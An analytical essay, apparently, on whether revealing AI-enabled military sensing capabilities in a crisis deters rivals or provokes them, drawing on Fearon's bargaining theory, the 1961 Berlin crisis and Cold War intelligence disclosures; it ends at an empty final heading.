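# Revealing AI-enabled intelligence capabilities in a crisis: when rivals read it as a threat

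## What a state gives away when it reveals an intelligence capability

Governments sometimes show a rival how much they can see by publishing a satellite photograph, describing a new surveillance system in a speech, or telling the rival's diplomats in private where its forces are. During a crisis, such a disclosure can stop a rival that was counting on surprise. It can also push the rival towards attack, because a state that can find the rival's forces may be able to hit them. This problem dates back to aerial reconnaissance, but machine learning has made it larger because armed forces now use the technology to find and follow military equipment in more imagery than human analysts could look through.

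### Crises, threats and assurances

A crisis is a short confrontation in which governments believe their most important interests are in danger, have little time to decide, and think war could follow. Crisis stability means that neither side thinks it would gain by striking first, so if both want to avoid war, neither feels pressure to attack. Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a government may still deliberately choose war under these conditions.

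*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) defines first-strike stability as a condition in which neither superpower believes that a crisis would give the other a reason to attack first. It compares the loss from striking first with the potential loss from waiting and risking an enemy strike. In a simplified version of that comparison, let F be what a leader expects to lose by striking first, S what the leader expects to lose by being hit first, and q the leader's estimate of the chance that the rival is about to attack. If the leader loses nothing by waiting when no attack comes, striking first looks better when F < qS, or q > F/S. With invented values of 60 for F and 100 for S, the leader would have to think an attack more than 60% likely. Revealing an intelligence capability can change all three estimates even if no weapons are moved.

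A threat is an expressed intention to harm a rival, usually tied to a demand. Threats fail more often than they work. Pauly's *When Do Threats Work?* (2025) cites three counts of US threats, with success rates of 18, 29 and 31 percent. Pauly argues that threats fail because targets often expect punishment whatever they do and so have no reason to give in. A government can address that fear with an assurance, which is a believable promise not to attack the rival if it holds back or complies. But whatever a government does to make its threat more credible tends to make this promise less credible. Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* distinguishes such a promise from ordinary reassurance, in which states persuade each other that they are harmless. A government that gives an assurance during coercion keeps threatening, and wants the target to believe both the threat and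 the condition attached to it.

Strategists have long wanted both stability and coercion. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) shows this in the work of Thomas Schelling, the economist usually associated with the idea of nuclear stability. In a 1961 memo on the Berlin crisis, Schelling advised President Kennedy that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to raise the enemy's sense of risk, with the destruction of the target incidental. Around the same time, he was co-writing a book on how to make an unwanted war less likely. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, later objected that the other side would answer three weapons with six, until somebody decided that the point was "to use the advantages for a first strike". Revealing a sensor is far milder than a nuclear demonstration, but Nitze's worry still applies because the sender of a signal does not control how the receiver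 interprets it.

### Finding, capability and method

Suppose a government publishes a photograph of a rival's mobile missile launcher. The finding is what intelligence has learned, in this case that a launcher was in a particular place at a particular time. The capability is the ability to learn such things repeatedly and on demand. The method is the sensors, data, models and access that make the capability work. The photograph reveals the finding, but the rival has to guess at the capability, because a lucky satellite pass and a system that can find every launcher in the country could produce the same picture. The picture's sharpness, angle and shadows may also point to a particular camera, which would give away part of the method.

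In 2019, President Trump tweeted a picture of a rocket that had exploded on an Iranian launch pad. Brumfiel (2022), in *Trump tweeted an image from a spy satellite, declassified document shows*, reported that the image was so crisp that Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in satellite imagery, at first thought a drone must have taken it. Outsiders identified the probable satellite within hours. According to Spaceflight Now's *Surveillance photos reveal apparent explosion on Iranian launch pad*, a New York Times journalist worked out from the shadows that the picture was taken between 1:30 and 2:30 in the afternoon. A graduate student then used orbital data compiled by amateurs to calculate that USA 224, a secret US satellite, had passed over the site shortly after 2:10.

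Robert Cardillo, a former director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses such imagery for the US government, told Brumfiel that Russia and Iran had surely studied the tweet. He also described the usual way to publish a finding while protecting the method, which is to release a lower-resolution picture from a commercial satellite.

A rival can learn something about the lens from a sharp photograph of a launcher, but almost nothing about the AI software that picked the launcher out of a million other frames. The rival therefore cannot tell whether an analyst searched for a week or a program searched for a second.

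### How a rival comes to know

A state gives away the least when it only claims to have a capability. In *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World's Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities*, Scolese (2026) told a public conference in May 2026 that the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, had added more than 200 satellites in two years and that hiding from them had become much harder. Rivals can count the satellites but cannot check the software. Some claims give rivals nothing to check. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* noted that US fact sheets on the 2026 war with Iran mentioned "special capabilities we can't list here!"

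A rival can check a published product, such as a photograph, a map or an intercepted call, because it knows whether its launcher was really there. Companies publish such products too, as a Chinese firm did with images of US forces in 2026. A live demonstration is stronger evidence. For example, a government might name a launcher's successive hiding places while the launcher is still moving between them, which would be hard to explain by luck. Using a capability in war can also demonstrate it, whether or not anyone intends to send a message. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), and the US command credited AI tools with helping it handle the data. But foreign military staff watching that campaign would struggle to tell how much the software contributed and how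 much was due to the aircraft and to target lists drawn up earlier.

Sometimes an insider leaks a capability without the government's consent. Universe Today's *Thanks to Trump, We've Got a Better Idea of the Capabilities* describes the case of Samuel Loring Morison, who went to prison for leaking US satellite photographs and was later pardoned. A rival can also discover a capability itself, much as the amateurs had already plotted the orbit of USA 224. Discovery makes it hardest for the owner to reassure the rival, because the owner may not know that the rival has found anything.

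### What AI adds to sensing

AI-enabled sensing is the use of machine learning to find, identify or track forces, or to predict their movement, from images, sound, signals or other data. The earlier example of the launcher under the trees also illustrates the steps.

People label many images, marking which shapes are launchers and which are lorries. A model trained on those labels then searches new images and reports each likely launcher with its position and, often, a level of confidence. Scolese said the reconnaissance office lets analysts detect hundreds of classes of object. Next, software combines sources. A blurred shape in a radar image is weak evidence on its own, but stronger if a military radio has just transmitted from the same clearing. After 2001, US forces used a simpler version of this in a program called Red Dot, which merged signals with satellite imagery to locate probable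 roadside bombs.

Tracking links detections over time, so it can show that a launcher seen at dawn and one seen at noon are the same launcher, and trace its route. Enough routes establish a unit's "pattern of life", or what it normally does. Software can then flag departures from that pattern, such as a garrison that empties at night or fuel trucks where none usually go. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes ASPEN, a program meant to do this and to anticipate events early enough to get "left of launch", meaning before a missile leaves the ground.

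Prediction is the least settled step, partly because the word covers two tasks. Predicting which road a launcher will take next depends on routes and habits, and is much easier than predicting whether a leader will order it to fire. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, April 2025) found no system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints, and attributed this to scarce data and the difficulty of modelling individual decisions. The later *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, February 2026) reported that AI had come to forecast world events about as accurately as experts do. But a state with an accurate probability still doesn't know what a particular leader has decided.

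### Speed and scale

A single image of a launcher is soon out of date. If the launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction, then t hours after the image is taken it could be anywhere in a circle of π(40t)² square kilometres. That is about 5,000 square kilometres after one hour and about 35 after five minutes, so cutting the delay by a factor of 12 shrinks the search area by a factor of 144. Real launchers keep to roads, so the true areas are smaller, but militaries value short delays for the same reason.

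Scale matters because a rival rarely depends on one launcher. Horowitz notes that a strike on a whole mobile force would require tracking all of its launchers at once, across a large country, and passing their positions to weapons before the launchers moved. A photograph of one launcher doesn't show that a state can do this, but evidence that it can process everything it collects within minutes comes much closer to showing it.

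US officials have been advertising this. Maven, a Pentagon AI project begun in 2017, detects objects in imagery and video, and the related Maven Smart System helps commanders act on such data. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, said that NGA was sifting millions of detections a day. An Army team of 20 people using the two systems had matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000, and in one exercise the time from sensing a target to engaging it fell from hours to minutes. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes the system processing damage reports after a strike and producing new target lists in minutes. Bredenkamp (2026), in *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture*, told Congress that the volume of data reaching NGA would more than triple by fiscal year 2032.

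Military use of AI has spread fast. More than 100,000 personnel were using Maven Smart System by September 2026 (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026), and in October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). Outside the United States, Singapore's armed forces have set up an AI centre within their digital command.

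The evidence for these systems' speed and volume is fairly good, but the public evidence for their accuracy is thin. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate. The Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* is classified. NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham, warned in May 2026 that expectations of constant awareness were ahead of reality (*NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*). Scolese conceded that when software fuses data, people cannot always verify the answer straight away, not least because the other side is trying to hide. A rival's planners see less than Congress does and may well assume the worst.

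### Defensive and offensive at once

A rival can see a warship's position and course and knows roughly what it carries, and the ship's government can order it home. Morgan (2013), in *Crisis Stability and Long-Range Strike*, argued that the United States must posture its forces to deter aggression without implying that an attack is imminent. Commanders can at least try to do this with ships and bombers, but it is much harder with a sensor. The coordinates that warn a government that missiles have left their garrison are the same ones a strike aircraft needs, and a rival cannot see which use the owner intends. A government also cannot visibly pull back a program running in a data centre.

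American institutions do little to separate the two uses. Whitworth listed "warning, targeting, and safety" as the core work of a single agency, NGA, and called Maven its "marquee targeting program". Foreign observers have noticed this, including the Russian outlet BFM.ru, whose August 2026 article *Украина стала одним из полигонов для обкатки системы Maven* described Maven as a system that gathers sensor data, recognises objects, assesses the threat they pose and determines which weapons could hit them.

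The suspicion that surveillance is preparation for an attack is much older than AI. In the 1950s the United States proposed that each superpower let the other fly reconnaissance over its territory, to show that neither was preparing a surprise attack. According to the encyclopedia article *Strategic stability*, the Soviet Union refused, arguing that the information could help an attacker. Both positions were reasonable, because the same information could serve either purpose. Phua, in RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), sees the same risk in present-day Asia, where a rival may mistake additional precautionary surveillance for preparation of targets.

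The comparison between striking and waiting shows how the same disclosure can deter a rival or make it more likely to strike. A government might show a rival that it has watched the rival's forces getting ready to attack. If the plan depended on surprise, striking first now looks worse. If F rises from 60 to 90 while S stays at 100, the rival would strike only if it thought an attack on itself was more than 90% likely. But the rival may conclude that its forces can no longer hide, which is most dangerous when the forces are nuclear. Being hit first then looks far worse. If S rises from 100 to 200 while F stays at 60, the threshold falls to 30%. The rival may also suspect that anyone watching so closely is choosing targets, which raises q, its estimate of how likely an attack is.

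## Correcting a rival's estimate of who would win

A government that wrongly believes its forces are well hidden will overestimate how well it would do in a war. It may hold out for terms that it could never win by fighting. The argument for revealing an intelligence capability is that doing so can lower those demands before a war starts. Most of this reasoning comes from the political scientist James Fearon, who asked why governments go to war even when they understand the harm it does.

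### Why a settlement should exist

War destroys things that both sides value, so both governments would do better to agree beforehand to whatever division of territory or influence a war would eventually produce. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, concluded that an explanation of war has to show what stopped the two sides from finding a deal that both preferred, not just that a government expected to gain from fighting.

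In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each, which is $50 minus the $20 cost. Neither should accept less than $30, but any split that gives both more than that is better than a fight. The two minimums add up to $60, and the remaining $40 is what the fight would have cost them together.

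In general, let p be the chance that state A wins a war and takes the whole stake, and let a and b be what the war would cost A and B, as shares of that stake. Fighting is worth p − a to A, so A will accept any share larger than that. Fighting is worth 1 − p − b to B, so B will let A have any share smaller than p + b. The bargaining range lies between these two limits, and its width is a + b, the combined cost of the war. Because each side's cost is measured against how much it values the stake, it also reflects resolve. A government that cares little about the stake has a high cost of war even if it expects little damage.

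Fearon needs three assumptions for this result. There must be some true value of p, even if nobody knows it. Leaders must not enjoy gambling, meaning that they like getting half of the stake for certain at least as much as an even chance of getting all or none of it. And the stake must be divisible. Fearon points out that even when governments fight over something that seems hard to divide, such as a capital city or a throne, they can usually pay each other or trade concessions on other issues, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. Where they can't, he thinks the obstacle is more often domestic politics than the issue itself.

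### How a wrong estimate hides the settlement

Suppose country A would win a war against country B with probability 0.7, partly because A's software can find B's mobile launchers. B knows nothing about the software and puts A's chance at 0.4. Whoever won, each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the disputed stake by fighting. A therefore expects 0.6 of the stake from a war and will accept no less in a settlement. B thinks it would win with probability 0.6 and expects 0.5 after losses, so it offers A at most 0.5. No split satisfies both, and each government thinks the other is being unreasonable.

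Now suppose that A reveals what it can do and B believes it. B's expected result from war falls to 0.2, so B will let A have up to 0.8. Any split that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 is now better than war for both sides. Between these two cases, the result depends on how far B changes its mind:

| A's chance of winning, as B sees it | Most that B will offer A | Splits that avoid war (A's share) |
|---|---|---|
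| 0.4 | 0.5 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | Exactly 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.8 |

A settlement exists as long as the disagreement about p is no larger than the combined cost of war. In the example, the disagreement was 0.3 and the combined cost was 0.2. B therefore doesn't have to be completely convinced, and a disclosure that gives it only a partial view of A's capability might be enough. Costlier wars also allow for a larger disagreement. If war cost each side 0.2, the original disagreement would not have prevented a deal.

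The settlement, however, leaves B with between 0.2 and 0.4 of the stake, when it had been holding out for half. That gives B a reason to dispute the evidence or, if it can't, to look for ways to change the real odds later.

### Why governments don't simply tell each other

If sharing information makes both sides better off, a lack of information cannot explain a war by itself. Something must also prevent governments from sharing it. Fearon argues that they have private information and reasons to misrepresent it.

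A government gains by exaggerating its chance of winning. If A's true chance were only 0.4, it would still like B to believe it was 0.7, because B would then concede up to 0.8 instead of 0.5. B knows this. If a mere statement could persuade B, a weak A would make the same statement as a strong one, so B would learn nothing from it. Fearon shows that in his model such statements do not change the risk of war. He finds the same problem in July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. German leaders largely discounted the warning. Their foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier.

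The usual remedy is a costly signal, which a rival believes because a state without the claimed strength or intent would lose too much by sending it. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and making public commitments that a leader would be punished for breaking. But some of these acts are convincing because they create a real risk of war.

A finding about B's own launchers is harder to fake than a boast because B can check it. It doesn't prove that A could find and hit the other launchers, so it may shift B's estimate only part of the way, say from 0.4 to 0.55. In the example, that is enough to make a settlement possible.

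Governments also have reasons to hide their strengths. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, and in 1903 they refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought that his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan's advantage came partly from its spies, who had given it a far better understanding of Russian strengths and weaknesses in the region than Russia had of Japan's. Sharing this intelligence might have made Russia more willing to compromise, but it would also have helped Russia prepare. Japan's chances depended on a surprise attack, so it kept its advantage secret and went to war.

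### Where a correct estimate is not enough

Two governments can agree about who would win and still fight. If one doesn't know how much the other cares about the stake, it can be rational for it to demand a little too much and accept some risk of war. Revealing a sensor may show A's strength without showing its willingness to use it.

A large advantage from striking first can also prevent a settlement. In the same example, after B has learned the truth, suppose attacking first adds 0.15 to either side's chance of winning. If A attacks first, it wins with probability 0.85, so it won't accept less than 0.75. If B attacks first, A's chance falls to 0.55, so B won't give A more than 0.65. This leaves no bargaining range, even though neither side is mistaken. Each would be safer if both could promise not to attack, but neither can bind itself. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and more information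 does not solve it. It gets worse if what A reveals convinces B that striking first is advantageous. A LessWrong essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument to a race for superintelligence and finds both kinds of danger, but argues that commitment problems are more serious.

*War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Erik Gartzke's reply to Fearon, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Governments keep secrets from each other all the time and rarely fight, so explaining why a particular dispute led to war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If that is right, the theory is hard to test. A disclosure can make war less likely, but a peaceful end to the crisis is only weak evidence that the disclosure helped.

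### When to reveal a secret during a crisis

Fearon's argument explains why information can prevent a war, but not when a government should give up a secret to provide it. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, 2024) presents a formal model of that choice, built by the Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. In the model, an aggressor and a defender each see the other's gain as their own loss. The model gives three reasons to reveal a new military capability during a crisis.

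A government can reveal a capability instead of using force. This makes sense when the government is much stronger than its rival but the rival is behaving as if it were not, as in the example with 0.7 and 0.4. The rival has to notice the disclosure and revise its estimate. Jensen and colleagues therefore want governments to accompany the disclosure with diplomacy and direct messages, so that the rival's intelligence services don't miss it.

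If the two sides are about equally strong, the purpose of disclosure is to make the rival take fewer risks. In this case the rival's leaders are gambling, perhaps because they think they are losing ground at home, and the disclosure is supposed to remind them of the risks and buy time for negotiation. To judge this well, a government needs detailed intelligence about those leaders and their relations with the armed forces. This is the least convincing of the three reasons for disclosure, because Fearon's bargaining range depends on leaders who don't like to gamble. Leaders who are already betting to recover a loss may respond to worse odds with a bigger bet.

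A government can also reveal a capability to compensate for setbacks in another war. Rivals who see its weapons perform poorly there lower their estimates of its strength, so it shows them something new while they are still revising those estimates. Jensen and colleagues expect Russia, because of its losses in Ukraine, to do this more than the United States. But a state whose reputation has just suffered has good reason to bluff, and its rivals know that.

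Jensen and colleagues illustrate their model with hypothetical crises, such as a Chinese air and naval quarantine of Taiwan and a standoff between China and the Philippines. These show how the model would apply, but they are not evidence that a rival would respond as it predicts. The model also covers military technology in general, and a rival can observe much of that, such as a hypersonic missile in flight, more easily than AI software. Jensen and colleagues also warn that revealing a capability under pressure could cause escalation or give the rival time to find a countermeasure.

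### Berlin, 1961: what the satellites showed

The Berlin crisis of 1961 comes close to the model's first case. The United States was far stronger in long-range nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union was acting as if the Americans had no such advantage. West Berlin, where Western troops were stationed, lay inside communist East Germany. After meeting Kennedy in Vienna in June, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded a German peace treaty by December that would make West Berlin a neutral "free city". East Germany began building the Berlin Wall in August.

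Khrushchev had claimed for years that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. In 1957, he told an American publisher that his country had "the absolute weapon", and in 1959 he announced that it was mass-producing ICBMs. Many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode, shows how little evidence there was. In August 1960, US intelligence agencies' predictions for mid-1963 ranged from 200 Soviet ICBMs (the Army and Navy) to 700 (the Air Force).

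That same month, an American satellite from the secret CORONA programme sent back film from orbit for the first time. That one mission produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. Even so, showing that the Soviets had few missiles was harder than finding missiles, because analysts had to check every place where they might be. By the summer of 1961, analysts could see that many suspected sites were empty or in early construction. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, had already told them that Khrushchev was bluffing.

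On 21 September 1961, US intelligence lowered its estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to 10–25, down from 50–100 in June. The State Department has since published the new estimate as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The American Prospect (1994) cites a later estimate of four Soviet ICBMs in place, all on low alert, when the United States had 185.

The analysts still had good coverage of only a little more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Air Force intelligence dissented and put the number at about 50. According to the fuller text in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), one of its arguments was that Moscow's aggressive foreign policy pointed to a substantial ICBM force, which is the conclusion Khrushchev wanted Americans to draw. The analysts also counted 250 to 300 launchers for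 medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe, so the Soviet Union could still devastate America's allies even though it was weak against the United States itself.

### What Gilpatric said

On 21 October, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric spoke to a group of business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia. The speech was a deliberate message from the top of the government. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), Gilpatric recalled that Kennedy had read the text in advance, the national security adviser had drafted parts of it, and the secretary of state had made changes.

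The excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength* are mostly about American weapons. Gilpatric listed 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles. He said that after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could hit back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in striking first. He also said that an enemy move that brought those weapons into play would be "an act of self-destruction on his part".

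Gilpatric was much more careful about revealing what the United States knew of Soviet forces. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) notes that he did not disclose how much Washington knew about the tiny Soviet ICBM force. He said only that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to accept Soviet boasts at face value. His statement let Moscow know that the United States had some way of checking those boasts, but he did not give the number of missiles or mention satellites.

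Moscow had other sources. Gilpatric told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had embarrassed the White House in early 1961 by informally telling reporters that there was no Soviet lead. On 25 September, four days after the new estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop reported that the maximum number of Soviet ICBMs was now thought to be "well under 50". That leak was more specific than anything Gilpatric said about Soviet missiles a month later.

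Soviet leaders knew how many missiles they had, so they could tell that the new American figures were much closer to the truth than the old ones. They would have been right to distrust more general claims of American strength, because American officials had reasons to exaggerate. While Kennedy's defence review was still under way, a US paper on public diplomacy, now in the State Department's published records, recommended avoiding any suggestion that the United States was weaker, "no matter what substantive facts the review may reveal".

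### What the speech could have changed

Moscow therefore cannot have learned from the speech how weak its own missile force was, but it could have learned that Washington knew. This differs from the original example, in which B had the odds wrong, but Fearon's reasoning shows why learning this could still matter.

Suppose that the American and Soviet governments would both put the United States' chance of winning a war at 0.7 if they had all the facts, but Soviet boasts have persuaded Washington that its chance is only 0.4. Fighting would do Washington harm equal to 0.1 of the stakes, so it would settle for a share as small as 0.3, and Moscow can safely demand the rest. Washington then learns the real odds from satellites and decides to fight rather than accept less than 0.6. If Moscow doesn't know that Washington has stopped believing its boasts, it will keep making the same demand, which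 now leads to war even though the two governments no longer disagree about who would win. Telling Moscow what Washington has learned removes that danger.

These numbers are far too small for a nuclear war, which could do both sides more harm than Berlin was worth to either. When war is that destructive, almost any settlement is better, and the contest is mainly about which government is more willing to risk disaster. Khrushchev's claims were useful to him because they might make Americans more afraid of that risk, and Gilpatric's message was that the claims no longer had that effect.

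The same intelligence also made an American attack look more feasible. Burr's documents show that on 5 September, Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, proposed contingency plans for a limited first strike on the few Soviet ICBMs if fighting broke out over Berlin. He wanted an alternative less catastrophic than the existing war plan, which involved thousands of nuclear weapons. On 20 September, General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, advised Kennedy to strike first if nuclear war became inevitable and the United States had located the key Soviet nuclear targets. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs tacitly rejected Kaysen's proposal in October, but Soviet missile sites were unprotected, and Burr cites a report to Kennedy that crews on routine standby could need up to three hours to launch. Although Gilpatric spoke of retaliation, a Soviet general who heard that the Americans could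 see behind the Iron Curtain had reason to consider the possibility of an American first strike.

### How Moscow answered

On 23 October, two days after the speech, the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovskiy, told a Communist Party congress that his country had solved the problem of destroying missiles in flight. If true, this would have made the American advantage less important. The claim also moved the argument from the number of Soviet missiles, which the United States could now count, to a defence system that was much harder to check.

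The CIA's *Soviet Public Statements Bearing on Anti-Missile Defense* (1961) noted that Moscow had not announced a successful test and probably did not have a working system yet. A Bulgarian military newspaper even took Malinovskiy to mean that the technology was still in development. But the report also found that past Soviet claims about new weapons, however exaggerated, usually had some basis in fact.

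It's hard to say how much of this was a reply to Gilpatric, because Khrushchev had already hinted at progress on missile defence in an interview on 5 September. In November, a Soviet artillery general said the Americans were being forced to admit Soviet superiority in missiles and missile defence. He added that American theories about destroying the Soviet Union within a few hours were "built on sand". The Soviet government did not lower its estimate of its own strength, at least in public.

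### Did it calm the crisis?

Bird and Bird credit the new intelligence with exposing Khrushchev's deception "just as the Berlin Crisis was coming to a head". It is hard to give the speech itself much of the credit, because Khrushchev dropped his December deadline on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke. Burr thinks he dropped it because he realised the West would not comply and was probably worried about a conflict. The two leaders were also writing to each other privately by then. The Alsop column and the earlier hints came before Khrushchev's decision and may have influenced it, but none of these documents shows that they did.

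The speech also did not bring immediate calm. Six days later, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in the Berlin Wall, before both sides pulled back the next day. When the interviewer asked Gilpatric in 1986 how important the speech had been, he said it had made his negotiations with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers easier when he went to Europe straight afterwards. He offered no evidence of its effect on Moscow.

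One argument is that the speech helped cause the Soviet missile deployment in Cuba a year later, because Khrushchev needed real strength once his bluff had failed. The September estimate makes this plausible. It predicted that Soviet ICBM numbers would not rise much until a new missile was ready, probably in the second half of 1962, but the Soviet Union already had plenty of medium-range missiles, which could reach the United States from Cuba but not from Soviet territory. In terms of Fearon's model, Khrushchev could no longer improve his bargaining position by misleading Washington about the odds, so he had more reason to change the odds themselves.

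But the Soviet disadvantage was real whether or not Gilpatric talked about it, and the United States was building more missiles anyway. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion. Gilpatric regarded the deployment as an important tactical step rather than a major strategic move, and said in another interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that it would complicate American policy on NATO and Berlin. The speech may have made Soviet threats over Berlin less useful in 1961 and missiles in Cuba more attractive in 1962. The evidence that it calmed the Berlin crisis is weak, mainly because of the dates, and the link to Cuba is plausible but unproven.

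## Capabilities that stop working once the rival knows

Gilpatric gave up little in 1961 by telling Moscow that the United States saw through its boasts, because the Soviet Union could not quickly build the missiles it lacked. Many intelligence capabilities are easier to counter once revealed. A navy that learns a rival is tracking its submarines by their noise can build quieter ones, and a government that learns someone is reading its messages can change its codes. Revealing such a capability may correct the rival's estimate of who would win, but it also helps the rival improve its chances.

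### What makes a capability clandestine

A clandestine capability loses much of its military value once the rival knows enough to counter it, usually because it depends on a weakness that the rival can repair. The term comes from Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020). Most weapons benefit from secrecy, but the term doesn't cover all of them. A government may hide an aircraft for years simply to delay the enemy's response, and the aircraft may fly just as well after the government reveals it.

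*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) gives the example of alleged American efforts to use cyber and electronic attacks to stop North Korean missiles before launch. If North Korea learned which flaws those attacks used, it could fix them. Keeping the attacks secret prevents this, but a secret capability can't deter anyone. North Korea would probably not believe a bare claim that Washington could disable its missiles, and a demonstration would show its engineers where to look for the flaws. If both sides in a dispute hold secrets like this, both may overrate their chances in a war, the problem Fearon described.

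Green and Long suggest two tests for deciding what to reveal: whether the owner has another way to do the same job, and how quickly and cheaply the rival could counter the capability. A government risks least by revealing a capability that has substitutes and that the rival would be slow to counter, and it has most reason to hide one that is irreplaceable and easy to counter. In International Security's podcast interview *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Austin Long called the remaining combinations more mixed and said that the two tests were a starting point, not a complete list.

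### Four Cold War cases

In the 1960s, the US Navy was very good at tracking Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. American officials believed that this tracking would warn them of a major war when hardly anything else could. They kept the capability secret because they expected the Soviet Navy to make its submarines harder to track fairly easily if it found out. John Walker, an American sailor who ran a spy ring, later revealed the capability to Moscow.

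Long told International Security that the Soviet Union radically changed its submarine programme in response. It built longer-range missiles so that its submarines could stay near the Soviet coast, protected by its own forces, instead of patrolling close to the United States. The US Navy took years to recover part of what it had lost. Walker may not have been the only cause. In *Article Review 145* (2020), James Holmes of the Naval War College links the Soviet retreat to general improvements in Western methods and to an old Soviet preference for defence.

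By the 1980s, American admirals were openly discussing their success against Soviet submarines in Congress. A former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb. American policy had changed because the admirals now expected the Soviets to respond more slowly. They had become confident that Soviet shipyards would struggle to build quiet submarines even if Moscow knew a good deal about how the Americans found them.

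According to East German intelligence sources, CANOPY WING was an American programme from the early 1980s for disrupting Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear forces. Green and Long think the United States hid it because nothing else could do the same job and the Soviet Union could fix the weakness fairly easily. The Soviet Union may have done so in the mid-1980s. If the sources' account is true, East German spies had found out about the programme, so hiding it did not protect it for long.

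In the third case, the United States revealed its intercepts. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace. American and Japanese listening posts intercepted the pilots' radio traffic. NSA's *Telegram From the National Security Agency* reported that at least one fighter based on Sakhalin island had fired live missiles. When Soviet officials denied knowing what had happened, the Reagan administration played the intercepted conversations in public.

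Green and Long think this disclosure did the United States little harm. The United States had other ways of listening to Soviet air defences, and Moscow would have had to pay for new procedures and encryption across a large bureaucracy that resisted change. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, disliked such releases. Its history, *American Cryptology Book IV*, criticizes the White House for using intelligence for foreign policy "regardless of security implications".

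The release also did harm that neither test covers. Japan owned some of the recordings. A press account in the CIA's files credits Prime Minister Nakasone with the decision to release the tape, but according to an NSA newsletter published in The Intercept's *Back in Time* (2019), the episode significantly shook the two countries' intelligence partnership. A capability that depends on an ally may be at risk even if the rival does nothing. The finding itself was sound. According to Johnson, in *KAL 007*, data from the airliner's flight recorders, which the Soviet Union recovered about two months later and hid until 1992, matched the American account.

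The United States let the Soviet Union know that its stealth aircraft were hard to detect by radar, but misled it about why. The Farewell Dossier, obtained by French intelligence, had shown American officials what Western technology the KGB was trying to steal, so they knew which false details Soviet spies would want. In 1988, the CIA judged that Moscow understood stealth well enough to anticipate the threat but found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter it. Green and Long call the campaign an apparent success, but they rely partly on the word of one of its architects and can say only that it may have strengthened deterrence.

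American officials also had unusually good information about how fast the Soviet Union could respond. Adolf Tolkachev, a leading engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau, spied for the United States from 1977 to 1985. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken 2020) describes how such sources helped US intelligence predict in 1985 that stealth aircraft could get through Soviet air defences for at least another decade. Mahnken thinks Americans understand today's China and Russia less well than they understood the Soviet Union in the late Cold War. Without such sources, a government has to guess at a rival's ability to respond, which is one of Green and Long's two tests.

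### Revealing a capability to provoke a reaction

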